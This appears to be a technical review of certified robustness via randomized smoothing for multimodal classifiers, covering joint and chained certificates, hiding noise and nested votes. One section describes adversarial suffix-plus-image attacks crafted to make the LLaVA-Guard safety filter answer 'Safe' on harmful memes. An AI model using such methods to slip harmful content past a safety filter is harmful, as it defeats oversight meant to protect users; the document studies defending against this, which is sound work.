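The first few word edits reduce the certified image radius only slightly, and the last ones reduce it much more, much as on the ellipse. Separate certificates from the same p would have limits of six words and a radius of 1.16, but an adversary who reaches both limits at once could leave the top class with 0.21 of the vote. The table assumes a text that is easy to classify, because p must be 0.99 even with nine in ten words hidden. Applying the text bound and the image bound one after the other is simpler but certifies a smaller region.

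### Why the Gaussian part helps

When text is the only source, F(t) is a step function, because noisy texts fall into groups with equal likelihood ratios and F jumps each time t passes one of those ratios. In the hiding example with three edited words, F would jump from 0.271 to 1 at t = 1, so no threshold gives p = 0.99. The worst-case classifier therefore has to return A on only 98.6% of the copies with ratio 1. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, call this a fractional knapsack problem, in which the noisy texts are the items, p is the size of the knapsack, and the solver cuts the last item to fit.

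Gaussian image noise removes the need to cut. Each text is paired with a continuous range of noisy images, so the joint ratio varies continuously instead of taking only a few values. F then rises smoothly and strictly from 0 to 1, so exactly one t satisfies the equation. The 98.6% in the example becomes the share of images on one side of a flat boundary, which is (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ) in the formula above.

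The gain is more in convenience than in strength, because a greedy solver already handles the staircase exactly. The joint certificate reduces to the knapsack certificate for text as the image change shrinks to zero, and to the ordinary Gaussian certificate when the text stays the same. Chen and colleagues show that a text-only certificate improves if the base classifier is restricted to hard yes-or-no outputs, because such a classifier cannot split an item. With Gaussian noise in the vote, the worst-case classifier is already hard, so this restriction no longer improves the certificate.

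### Computing the certificate

Delattre and colleagues give a six-step algorithm for one pair of budgets.

1. Draw noisy pairs of text and image, count how often the base classifier returns A, and take the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound as p.
2. List the altered texts that the text budget allows.
3. For each altered text, solve F(t) = p by repeatedly halving an interval that contains t.
4. Compute V at that t.
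5. Take the smallest V over all the altered texts.
6. Certify the pair of budgets if that value is above the decision threshold.

Because V rises with t, taking the lower end of the final interval in step 3 can only understate V, which keeps rounding errors on the safe side. A similar search finds the largest safe image radius for a given text budget, and the defender again takes the lower end.

Language models read text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from vocabularies of tens of thousands, so checking every altered text in step 2 would be impractical. With 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion ways to append just two. *Uniform replacement* noise removes the need for this search. Each token changes with probability β into another token from the vocabulary, with all the others equally likely. V therefore depends only on how many tokens the adversary changed, and one altered text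 per budget is enough. Chen and colleagues also shorten the sum over noisy texts by grouping those texts according to how many tokens differ from the clean text and how many differ from the altered one. For m changed tokens, the ratio takes only 2m + 1 values.

Delattre and colleagues prefer uniform replacement to hiding tokens when the adversary appends a suffix. Under hiding noise, the altered input can never keep more than a share βᵐ of the vote, where β is now the chance of hiding a token. Uniform replacement has no such ceiling. Chen and colleagues prove that uniform replacement certifies at least as much as hiding for the same p and β, but that its advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows. In their suffix experiments with Llama-3-8B, uniform replacement had no advantage. At β = 0.5, hiding certified an average suffix of 12.35 tokens and uniform replacement 11.47, presumably because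 the model handled hidden tokens better than randomly replaced ones.

### A test on a safety filter

Delattre and colleagues tested the joint certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that takes an image, a text and a written safety policy and outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe". They wanted cases where only the combination is harmful, so they started from the Hateful Memes dataset and discarded every text that the filter flagged without the image. They then erased the lettering from the meme images and checked that the filter classified each image alone as safe. This left 400 pairs that were unsafe together. The adversary appends tokens to the text and changes the image within a Euclidean budget to get the answer "Safe". The defender pads every text to a fixed length, so that appending a token counts as replacing a padding token.

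Each vote used 10,000 noisy pairs and a failure probability of 0.01. The text noise replaced suffix tokens with probability 0.25, and a denoising model cleaned the noisy images before they reached the filter. The averages below cover 100 pairs for which at least one method produced a certificate.

| Smoothing | Mean image radius | Mean text budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
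| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image radius in the table applies at a text budget of one token. Against a suffix, covering both sources lowers each average by about 6%. The two joint averages can't be combined into one guarantee, because the larger text budget comes with a smaller image radius. At each input's largest text budget, the mean image radius was 3.21. When σ was 0.5, 38% of the pairs were certified correct against three appended tokens together with an image change of 0.5, and when σ was 1, 36% were. With five or more appended tokens, almost no pairs were certified, even without an image change.

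The joint vote did much worse when the adversary could replace tokens anywhere in the text, certifying 0.33 replaced tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words often changes whether a prompt is unsafe. This explains why budgets are low under both methods, but not why they are lower under the joint vote. A likely reason is that budgets are whole numbers. At β = 0.25, certifying one token requires a p of about 0.75, so image noise that pushes p just below that level reduces the budget from one token to zero.

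Replacement noise over the full text also cut accuracy to 34% at β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and to 3% at β = 0.5, on pairs that the unsmoothed filter classified with 100% accuracy. Noise restricted to the suffix left accuracy at 94% and 88%, because it leaves the original prompt unchanged. The favourable suffix results therefore depend on the defender knowing where the adversary's text begins.

Changing β exchanges the number of certified inputs for the size of the text budget. These results are for suffixes, with σ = 1.

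| β | Mean largest text budget | Mean image radius at that budget | Certified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 4.99 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.24 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 8.00 | 4.57 | 41% |

At β = 1, the noise replaces every suffix token, so the adversary's text has practically no influence and the budget should be close to unlimited. The value of 8.00 is probably the largest budget tested. The image radii aren't comparable between rows, because a higher β leaves fewer and easier inputs in the average. The sample may also be small. Before rounding, all four percentages are multiples of 1/17 (the first is 82.35%, or 14/17), which would fit a set of only 17 inputs.

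Two further tests suggest that the method also works on other datasets. On MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark with 1,680 samples, the mean text budget was 3.62 tokens and the mean image radius was 3.37. Those averages cover only the 7.5% of samples whose text and image were harmful only in combination. On census records with numerical and categorical fields, a linear classifier kept more than 30% certified accuracy up to a numerical change of 1.9 when the categories were fixed. When two categories were altered, it certified nothing beyond a numerical change of 0.75.

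### What a threshold of 0.000046 means

An image radius of 3.99 is much larger than the radii in the earlier Gaussian examples, and most of it comes from the decision rule. The smoothed filter outputs "Unsafe" whenever the probability of an unsafe vote exceeds τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one noisy copy in 22,000, instead of requiring a majority. The certificate guarantees only that this probability stays above τ.

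The image radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), which is 3.91σ larger with the low threshold τ than with a majority vote. At σ = 1, an input with p = 0.53 has a certified radius of 3.99, compared with 0.08 under a majority vote.

The text budgets depend on the threshold even more. If one token is changed at β = 0.25, three quarters of the noisy copies still contain the change, and the worst-case classifier assigns none of them to the top class. The top class then gets at most about a quarter of the vote, for any p that 10,000 votes can establish. A majority threshold would therefore reduce every text budget at β = 0.25 to zero.

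Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, and it is in the sense that a single unsafe vote among thousands is enough to block an input. A safety team may want that, but it is an extremely lenient requirement for certification, and it can lead the filter to block harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues, whose choice of τ the hybrid experiments follow, address this with a detector prompt that produced no false alarms on the normal requests in their test datasets. Anyone who copies the threshold needs to check for false alarms on their own harmless traffic, with all the noise applied.

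A deployed filter also has to detect such a rare event. If an attack pushes the probability of an unsafe vote down to just above τ, 10,000 copies contain 0.46 unsafe votes on average and have a 63% chance of containing none. The filter would then let the input through even though the certificate for the ideal vote is correct. About 100,000 copies would reduce that chance to 1%. The radii are hard to rely on unless the filter takes at least that many votes for each request.

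The attack experiments fit this reading. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 of the pairs by alternately adjusting the suffix and the image, using gradients to raise the share of "Safe" votes. Attacks within the certified budgets reached 74%, far below the 99.995% they would have to exceed to violate the certificate. Tripling the image budget raised the share only to 77%, but four extra tokens raised it to 90%. The paper's description of the table treats these figures as shares of successful trials, but its conclusion that nothing was violated makes sense only if they are vote shares. Under a majority vote, these attacks would typically have succeeded even within the certified budgets. The experiments are a weak test of how tight the certificate is, because each vote share was estimated from 1,000 copies, too few to distinguish 99.9% from 99.995%.

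### Run time

Certifying one input with 10,000 copies on an H100 GPU took about 156 seconds for images alone and about 500 seconds for the joint certificate over the full range of text budgets. Solving for thresholds and radii took less than a second of that. One p is enough for the whole region under a fixed noise distribution, so the extra time suggests that the default implementation takes a new vote for each text budget. If so, the failure probabilities add up, and a defender who wants to rely on the whole frontier at once has to divide α among the votes.

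A one-shot version, with the maximum suffix length fixed at eight tokens, took about 44 seconds. It lowered the mean image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the mean text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. It matches the one-vote idea most closely and seems a better starting point than the full frontier unless a fraction of a token in the text budget matters. Faster processing of the model passes cut the default running time by about 30% without changing the certificate.

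### Hiding parts of every source

The joint vote can use hiding noise on all sources, which avoids the need for any measure of size other than a count. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, keep kᵢ randomly chosen elements out of the nᵢ in source i and hide the rest. An element can be a pixel, a video frame or a short piece of audio. If the adversary modifies up to rᵢ elements of source i, the altered elements all stay hidden with a probability that is the product of the single-source probabilities. The worst-case map is again p − Δ, now with

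Δ = 1 − ∏ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ)/C(nᵢ, kᵢ).

An alternative to sampling each source separately is to pool the elements of all sources and hide a random part of the pool, as in the single-image method of Levine and Feizi. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on RAVDESS, a set of video recordings of people expressing emotions, with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames per recording. They kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames when sampling separately, and 3,000 frames when sampling from the pool. These settings gave similar accuracy without an attack. When the adversary could modify 8 image frames and 8 audio frames, separate sampling certified more than 40% of the recordings correctly, while pooled sampling certified none.

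Part of that difference comes from the number of votes. In this setting, Δ is about 0.39 with separate sampling, so p has to exceed 0.89, and about 0.46 with pooled sampling, so p has to exceed 0.96. Wang and colleagues took only 100 votes per recording at α = 0.001. Even a unanimous vote then gives a lower bound on p of only 0.93, so pooled sampling could not have certified any recording, however good the model was. Separate sampling reaches the same limit at 10 modified frames of each kind, where its Δ is also about 0.46 and its certified accuracy is also zero. More votes would probably have narrowed the gap between the methods, though a lower Δ at similar accuracy is a real advantage.

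Separate sampling can also be adjusted when the adversary can alter more of one source than another. In a road-detection task with a colour image and a depth image, Wang and colleagues held the total number of visible pixels at 10,000 and varied the split. Showing fewer pixels from the source that the adversary could alter more gave better certificates. The method also covers added and deleted elements, which are less harmful than modified ones. With 10 frames of each kind, certified accuracy was above 40% for additions and above 60% for deletions.

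Hiding works best when the evidence is redundant, as an emotion is across the frames of a video. Delattre and colleagues applied the same kind of sampling to 100 of their memes, where the harmful meaning may depend on one word and one part of the picture. The average unsafe vote fell from 100% to 12% with half of the elements visible, and to 5.6% with a fifth visible. They report that no meme exceeded the certification threshold. This cannot be the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ used for their own method, because an average of 12% is far above it. Their conclusion still holds for the typical meme, because one altered token can change the vote by up to Δ = 0.5 when half of the tokens are visible and 0.2 when a fifth are, more than the average vote in either case.

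### Noise modelled on the attack

An adversary can disguise a network connection by padding packets, delaying them, or inserting dummy packets. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) smooths against all three with one mechanism that imitates these changes when it generates noisy copies. Padding and delays add to numerical values, while an inserted packet changes the sequence itself, so the noise is again a mix of continuous and discrete. Delattre and colleagues describe the method as an ad hoc certificate built from composed noise distributions, in contrast to their general formula.

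Yan and colleagues tested six traffic classifiers on two datasets against three attacks that combine several kinds of change. They report much stronger guarantees than three earlier certification methods, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic. They also paired the certified classifiers with anomaly detectors, so that changes too large for the certificate to cover make the traffic look abnormal. The combination kept a high success rate across attack strengths. This is a good answer to the usual complaint that certified regions are too small to matter, because the certificate has to cover only the changes that the detector would miss.

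### Choosing parts, then adding noise

Scholten et al.'s hierarchical smoothing also combines two kinds of randomness in one vote, but it certifies against a single perturbation that changes at most m pixels and has a total Euclidean length of at most ε. It adds Gaussian noise to each pixel independently with probability s, and marks the noisy pixels in an extra image channel for the base classifier.

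A copy in which some altered pixel escapes selection shows that pixel's exact value, so it can come from the clean image or the altered one but not from both. With Δ = 1 − sᵐ, the worst-case map is the same formula as for hidden words and a noisy image, with ε in place of r. The certificate holds if

ε < σ( Φ⁻¹((p − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ))) ).

Selecting every pixel (s = 1) gives the ordinary Gaussian certificate, which uses only the limit on length. Replacing the noise with a "hidden" symbol gives the p − Δ certificate, which uses only the limit on the number of pixels.

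On CIFAR-10, Scholten and colleagues let the adversary change up to three pixels, with a total change of length at most 0.35. They tried many noise settings for each method and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Hierarchical smoothing reached combinations that neither adding Gaussian noise to the whole image nor hiding pixels could match, and one of the best settings used s = 0.85. They found the same pattern on Cora-ML, a network of linked scientific papers, with an adversary who deletes up to 40 features of one paper.

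The improvement comes from the noise level the classifier can tolerate. At s = 0.85, 15% of the pixels reach it unchanged and marked as such, so it can handle much stronger noise on the others. The formula itself gives a smaller radius for the same σ and p. With p = 0.99 and three altered pixels, the radius is 1.24σ, whereas ordinary Gaussian smoothing would certify 2.33σ. The approach is worth trying only if the adversary can alter just a few pixels. At s = 0.85, even a unanimous vote certifies at most four, since 0.85⁵ is below one half.

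## Applying the bounds one after the other, and why the order matters

The exact joint map of Delattre and colleagues combines the likelihood ratios of both kinds of noise. A defender who has only a separate worst-case map for each source, for example because one comes from a numerical solver or someone else's proof, can still get a simultaneous guarantee. The defender takes a joint vote, then puts p and one source's budget into that source's map. The defender then puts the output into the other source's map as its p, together with the other budget. If the final value is above the decision threshold, the prediction is certified for both budgets at once.

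Certified radii can't be chained like this, because a radius gives only the budget at which the vote reaches one half. The map also gives how much of the majority is left at smaller budgets. Suppose a classifier takes a captioned picture as input, the noise hides each word with probability 0.9, the image noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and p = 0.95. An image change of 0.5σ lowers p to 0.874 at worst. Starting from 0.874, the map for hiding noise allows four edited words, compared with five if the image is unchanged.

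### Why the chained bound is valid

Suppose the clean input is an image x with a text w, and the adversary changes them to x′ and w′. The proof goes through the intermediate input (x′, w), which has the altered image but the original text. Nobody has to construct this input or run the classifier on it.

Only the image changes between (x, w) and (x′, w). For each noisy image, averaging over the text noise gives the probability that the base classifier returns A. The Neyman-Pearson bound holds for these probabilities as well as for yes-or-no outputs, so the probability of A at (x′, w) is at least the output of the image map. Only the text changes between (x′, w) and (x′, w′), so the text map applies next. Its input should be the probability of A at (x′, w), which is unknown, but we can use the image map's lower bound instead. This can only make the final result smaller, because the output of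 a worst-case map rises with its input p.

The proof requires the noise on the two sources to be independent. The text map must also be valid for every image, using only the probability of A. Some certificates need more information than that. For example, the higher-order certificate also uses the gradient of the smoothed probability. It could be the first map in a chain but not a later one, because nobody has measured the gradient at the intermediate input.

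The proof also works through (x, w′), so both orders are valid. They start from the same lower bound on p, so the defender can compute both and keep the better result without splitting the failure probability α between them. With three sources, there are six orders to try.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove the same two-step inequality for differential privacy, which limits how much the output of a randomized computation reveals about any one person's record. An observer sees the output and tries to tell which of two data sets it came from. Dong and colleagues describe the difficulty of this task with a *trade-off function*, which gives the lowest possible rate of misses for each rate of false alarms.

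In smoothing, suppose the observer raises an alarm whenever the base classifier returns a class other than A. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − p on clean copies, and the miss rate is the probability of A on attacked copies. A worst-case map is therefore a trade-off function evaluated at 1 − p.

In the privacy setting, chaining covers a data set in which several records change, one after another. Dong and colleagues use a different rule, *composition*, for several computations with independent noise on the same data. Composition gives the exact trade-off function for all the outputs taken jointly. The exact joint map for a smoothed classifier is an instance of composition. Composition gives the same result in any order, so the order affects how loose the chained bound is but not what the adversary can do.

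### Two sources with the same kind of noise

For two Gaussian sources, chaining the maps gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r₁/σ₁ − r₂/σ₂).

The Φ⁻¹ in the later map cancels the Φ in the earlier one, so the two shifts add up and the order makes no difference. For a threshold of one half, the certified region is a diamond:

r₁/σ₁ + r₂/σ₂ < Φ⁻¹(p).

The diamond lies inside the exact ellipse and touches it only where the adversary perturbs a single source. In the earlier example with a video frame and a sound clip, the separate radii are 1.16 and 0.23. If the adversary uses the same fraction of each radius, the diamond allows 0.58 and 0.12, while the ellipse allows 0.82 and 0.16. Chaining therefore makes each budget about 29% smaller. With four Gaussian sources, the diamond allows a quarter of each radius, while the ellipse allows half.

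Chaining certifies a smaller region because it assumes a different worst-case classifier at each step. The classifier that loses the most votes when the frame changes has its boundary at right angles to that change. The one that loses the most when the sound changes has its boundary at right angles to the sound change, and no single flat boundary can be at right angles to both. The ellipse is as easy to compute as the diamond, so there is no reason to use the diamond for independent Gaussian noise on separate inputs.

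The loss from chaining is smaller for two sources with hiding noise. Chaining subtracts Δ₁ + Δ₂ from p, and the order again makes no difference. The exact map subtracts 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂), which is smaller by Δ₁Δ₂ because chaining counts twice the copies that show altered parts of both sources. For Δ₁ = 0.1 and Δ₂ = 0.2, chaining subtracts 0.30 and the exact map subtracts 0.28.

### An edited caption and a noisy image

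The order matters when the two maps have different shapes. In the earlier example of a picture with a caption, suppose p = 0.95 and the adversary edits one word and changes the image by 0.5σ. The edited word gives Δ = 0.1 because it appears in one noisy copy in ten.

If we apply the Gaussian map first, it lowers 0.95 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.95) − 0.5) = Φ(1.645 − 0.5) = Φ(1.145) = 0.874. The hiding map then subtracts 0.1, which leaves 0.774.

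Applying the hiding map first lowers p from 0.95 to 0.85. Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.036, subtracting 0.5 gives 0.536, and Φ(0.536) is 0.704.

In the exact joint formula from the previous section, (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ) is 0.944. The Gaussian map lowers this to 0.863, and multiplying by 1 − Δ gives 0.777. Dong and colleagues give the same formula for composition, where it shrinks the graph of the trade-off function towards the origin by a factor of 1 − Δ.

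| Calculation | Lowest vote share for A | Certified image radius with one edited word |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian map, then hiding map | 0.774 | 1.39σ |
| Hiding map, then Gaussian map | 0.704 | 1.04σ |
| Exact joint map | 0.777 | 1.45σ |

For a threshold of one half, if the Gaussian map is applied first, the vote must still be above 0.5 + Δ before the hiding map lowers it by up to Δ, so the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.5 + Δ)). If the hiding map is applied first, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − Δ). The second radius is a quarter smaller, although the votes, the noise and the adversary are the same.

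The slopes of the two maps explain the gap. The hiding map has slope 1, so a loss of 0.1 before it is still a loss of 0.1 after it. The slope of the Gaussian map is

exp( sΦ⁻¹(p) − s²/2 ), where s = r/σ.

The slope of the Gaussian map is the likelihood ratio at the boundary of the worst-case region, because the next votes to be lost are that many times more probable under the attacked noise than under the clean noise. For s = 0.5, the slope is 2.0 at p = 0.95 and 1.5 at p = 0.85, and it averages 1.7 between them. If the hiding map comes first, the Gaussian map therefore enlarges its loss of 0.1 to 0.17, whereas the loss stays at 0.1 if the hiding map comes last. This difference of 0.07 accounts for the gap between 0.774 and 0.704.

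The effect is larger when the winning class has a larger share of the vote, because the Gaussian map is steeper there. The next table uses the earlier text-and-image example, with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5.

| Edited words | Radius, Gaussian map first | Radius, hiding map first | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
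| 5 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

All three calculations stop at six words, because without an image change each reduces to p − Δ. With the Gaussian map first, chaining loses at most about 0.07 of the radius, which is acceptable if the exact map isn't available. With the hiding map first, it loses nearly half of the radius at one edited word and most of it from three words on.

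### A low threshold can reverse the order

The Gaussian map should come first for any majority vote, but not for every decision rule. With a general threshold τ, the two radii are

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ + Δ)) with the Gaussian map first, and

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − Δ) − Φ⁻¹(τ)) with the hiding map first.

In either order, the hiding map subtracts Δ from the probability, and Φ⁻¹ converts that drop into a loss of radius, measured in standard deviations. The loss is smallest around one half, where a drop of 0.1 reduces the radius by about 0.25σ, and is much larger near 0 and 1. The drop happens just above the threshold τ if the Gaussian map is applied first, and just below p if the hiding map is. Since Φ⁻¹ is symmetric around one half, applying the Gaussian map first gives the larger radius exactly when p + τ > 1. When τ is one half, this holds for every input with a majority class.

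At the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ that Delattre and colleagues use for their safety filter, applying the Gaussian map first gives the larger radius only if p exceeds 0.99995, which almost never happens. Even 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.01 establish only that p is at least 0.9995. If such a filter used hiding noise on the text, with p = 0.95 and Δ = 0.1, the radius would be 2.93σ with the Gaussian map first and 4.95σ with the hiding map first.

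The defender can certify an even larger radius by splitting the image change into two parts, one before the text edit and one after it. Any route from the clean input to the altered one gives a valid bound, and two Gaussian shifts along the same line add up without loss. The best point to apply the hiding map is where it lowers the vote from 0.55 to 0.45, which certifies 5.30σ, close to the exact 5.48σ. Splitting doesn't help with a majority threshold, because among the points that still leave a majority, the hiding map reduces the certified radius least at the very end.

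### More than two sources

With several sources, the best approach is to use the exact rule to merge those with the same kind of noise, and to chain only the merged maps. Suppose a classifier has two inputs with Gaussian noise, shifted by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, and a caption with hidden words. The exact rule combines the two shifts into one of 0.5, whereas chaining would add them to 0.7. The Gaussian map with a shift of 0.5 then goes before the hiding map, assuming a majority vote.

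Exact calculations for many different kinds of noise can be very slow. Dong and colleagues show that composition comes close to a Gaussian map when there are many sources and each one reveals only a little. In one of their examples with ten computations, the Gaussian approximation is within 0.013 of the exact trade-off function everywhere. They also give an error bound, which a defender would have to subtract because an approximation alone doesn't prove anything. This bound doesn't cover hiding noise, but the factor 1 − Δ can account for that noise exactly.

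*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) composes *privacy profiles* instead of trade-off functions, because trade-off functions describe composition exactly but give no practical procedure for arbitrary combinations of noise. For each factor e^ε, a privacy profile gives the smallest δ for which the probability of any outcome under one input is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Each pair (ε, δ) gives a lower bound on the top class's probability after an attack, such as (p − δ)/e^ε, and the defender can use the highest one. Hiding noise corresponds to the pair ε = 0 and δ = Δ, which gives p − Δ again.

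### Smoothing the same input repeatedly

A defender can also stack smoothing against a single kind of perturbation, for example by smoothing an image classifier with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 and then smoothing the result with standard deviation 0.4. If the inner stage has *soft outputs*, meaning it passes on class probabilities, the two stages are equivalent to one average over the sum of the two noises, so their order makes no difference. With *hard outputs*, where the inner stage passes on only the winning class, the stages don't reduce to a single average, and their order can change the classifier.

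*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing* (Rostermundt and Anderson, 2025) proves the soft-output result for any number K of Gaussians and all K! orders. Since any of the K stages can come last, each stage's certificate holds for the final classifier. The paper therefore bases the certified radius on the largest standard deviation, which would be 0.4 in the example.

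That radius is valid but smaller than it needs to be. The paper defines its "mixture" as a convolution, so each noisy copy contains the sum of K independent Gaussian draws. This sum is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the individual variances. Noise of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore gives √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the method is ordinary smoothing with one wider Gaussian. At p = 0.99, the ordinary formula certifies a radius of 1.16, while the paper's certifies 0.93. The gap widens with K. Ten standard deviations evenly spaced from 0.25 to 0.5 combine to give noise of about 1.21, so a radius based on the largest, 0.5, is only 41% of what the same vote can certify.

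The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments seem to draw each copy's noise from just one of the Gaussians, picked at random, rather than summing draws from all of them. This is also what "mixture" usually means. With up to 100 Gaussians whose standard deviations were between 0.25 and 0.5, clean accuracy stayed close to that of a single Gaussian at 0.5. The sum of 100 such draws would have a standard deviation of about 3.8, which would make any image with pixel values from 0 to 1 unrecognizable.

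If so, the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, and the radii may be too large. For an equal mixture of σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 with p = 0.99, a radius based on σ = 0.5 would be 1.16. With 3,072 pixel values, the worst-case classifier can infer a copy's noise level from its distance to the clean image. It can then use a separate boundary for each level, with A getting 99% of the clean votes at both. After a change of length 1.16, A gets 50% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and 1% at σ = 0.25, or about a quarter overall. Rostermundt and Anderson report significantly higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing at intermediate radii, but that gain would need a new proof.

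### Showing the classifier several noisy copies

Giving the base classifier two noisy copies of the same image is very different from adding noise twice to one copy. The second copy helps the classifier recognise the image, but it also reveals more of the adversary's change. If the noise in the two copies has standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the noise in their best weighted average has a standard deviation of only 0.24, and the certificate has to use that value.

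The rule follows from the ellipse. Both copies contain the same change of length r, so r takes the place of both r₁ and r₂. For any number of copies with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the certified radius is

Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

With n equally noisy copies, the radius for a given p shrinks by a factor of √n. Two equal copies therefore need σ = 0.71 each to give the same radius as one copy with σ = 0.5. Chaining the bounds would again be more conservative, giving an effective noise level of 0.17 instead of 0.24 for the copies with σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4.

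Rostermundt and Anderson describe their own rule as stronger than this one. The comparison is misleading because their classifier receives only one copy with all the noise added together, and none of the less noisy versions.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to classifiers that process an image in several steps, where each step can depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. This dependence does not weaken the certificate, because the composition theorem of Dong and colleagues requires only that each step meet its own bound for every possible result of the earlier steps. For Gaussian noise, the squares of the shifts then add up as usual.

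Lyu and colleagues use this against an adversary who may change every pixel by a small amount. The maximum Euclidean length of such a change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it can be large. Their method uses part of its budget on a very noisy copy of the whole image, from which a model predicts a mask for the parts that matter. It then adds noise to the masked image. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the largest possible change to what remains is half as long, so half as much noise gives the same protection. The classifier then labels a weighted average of the two noisy images.

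They report better accuracy than smoothing without the adaptive step on CIFAR-10, CelebA (face photographs) and ImageNet. The gain on ImageNet was at most a few percentage points, and certification took about twice as long. The approach should help most when a small part of a large image decides the class. A mask that keeps nearly the whole image barely reduces the noise, and the first step has still used up some of the budget.

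### Choosing the noise along the way

In that method, the defender fixes the noise level of each step in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a *privacy filter*, which keeps a running total of the squared shifts and stops the process before the total exceeds a preset limit. Each step can then use whatever noise level seems best at the time, and the certificate depends only on the limit.

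The method applies the filter to a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Each step moves the picture slightly towards the real input and adds fresh noise. This reveals a little about the input each time, so once the filter's budget runs out, the model finishes the picture without using the input again. An ordinary classifier then labels the picture. The certified radius is the usual Gaussian one, with σ set by the filter's limit.

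On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.5, the adaptive method classified 46.8% correctly without abstaining, compared with 38.4% for a simpler method that adds noise once and removes it in one step. Most of that gain remains without adapting to the input. The adaptive method takes an inner vote over five denoised pictures for each noisy draw, and an existing multi-step denoiser with the same vote but no adaptation reached 45.6%, three images fewer. At σ = 1, the one-step method was still the best, with 62.0% against 60.4%. All these figures are for radius zero, so they don't show whether the adaptive method certifies larger perturbations.

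The algorithm as printed also needs checking before anyone relies on it. It sets the filter's initial budget to 1/σ, which may be only a misprint, but the proof needs 1/σ² because the filter subtracts squared shifts. The two values agree at σ = 1. At σ = 1.5 and σ = 2, where the method did best, the printed budget would pass more of the input to the classifier than the certificate allows.

Adaptive steps can also connect different sources. In a joint vote over a picture and its caption, the noisy caption could determine which part of the picture the classifier examines. The certified region stays the same as long as the image noise meets its bound for every possible noisy caption. The selection must never use the original caption, because the adversary could then change the selection with an edit that no noise covers.

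## A vote inside a vote: choosing the inner and the outer source

In a joint vote, every noisy picture comes with its own noisy caption. Because p is an average, it can't distinguish a classifier that is slightly unsure everywhere from one that is nearly always right but fails completely on some captions. A nested vote separates these cases. The defender draws noise for the outer source, keeps that draw fixed, and takes a vote over noise for the inner source. The winner of the inner vote becomes one ballot in the outer vote. If the caption is the outer source, each outer draw hides some of its words, and the inner vote classifies thousands of noisy pictures, each paired with that same partly hidden caption.

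### The certificate and its proof

Let A be the outer source, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_A, and B the inner source. (The letters now stand for sources, not classes.) Before sampling, the defender fixes an inner budget r_B. An outer sample counts as a success only if its inner vote returns the top class with a certified radius of at least r_B. If p(r_B) is the probability of a success, the certificate covers every inner change within r_B combined with every outer change shorter than

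r_A = σ_A·Φ⁻¹(p(r_B)).

For the proof, let s(a) equal 1 if the inner vote at the outer input a returns the top class for every inner input within r_B of the clean one, and 0 otherwise. Because s is a yes-or-no function of the outer input alone, the ordinary Gaussian certificate applies to it. When noise is added to the clean outer input, s equals 1 with probability at least p(r_B). After an outer change of length r, that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(r_B)) − r/σ_A), which is above one half whenever r is below r_A. If the adversary also changes the inner input by up to r_B, the inner vote still returns the top class wherever s equals 1, so the top class wins more than half of the ballots.

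The inner change can differ from ballot to ballot, and can even depend on the outer noise, as long as it stays within r_B each time. The proof also works with other kinds of noise. With hiding noise on the outer source, the condition becomes p(r_B) − Δ > ½. Any valid certificate can serve as the inner one, including one that needs no sampling.

Each choice of r_B gives a rectangle of safe budgets. The table shows an example with α = 0.005 for each success rate. The last two columns assume that the sampled share of successes equals the true rate.

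| Inner radius r_B | Success rate | Outer radius, rate known exactly | With 200 outer samples | With 50 outer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 2.05σ_A | 1.54σ_A | 1.08σ_A |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.28σ_A | 0.97σ_A | 0.65σ_A |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.52σ_A | 0.28σ_A | 0.03σ_A |

The certified region is the union of the rectangles, and it looks like a staircase because a larger inner budget leaves fewer successes and so a smaller outer radius. In a joint vote, one estimate of p covers the whole region, but here each r_B has its own success rate. To rely on all three rectangles at once, a defender has to divide α among them.

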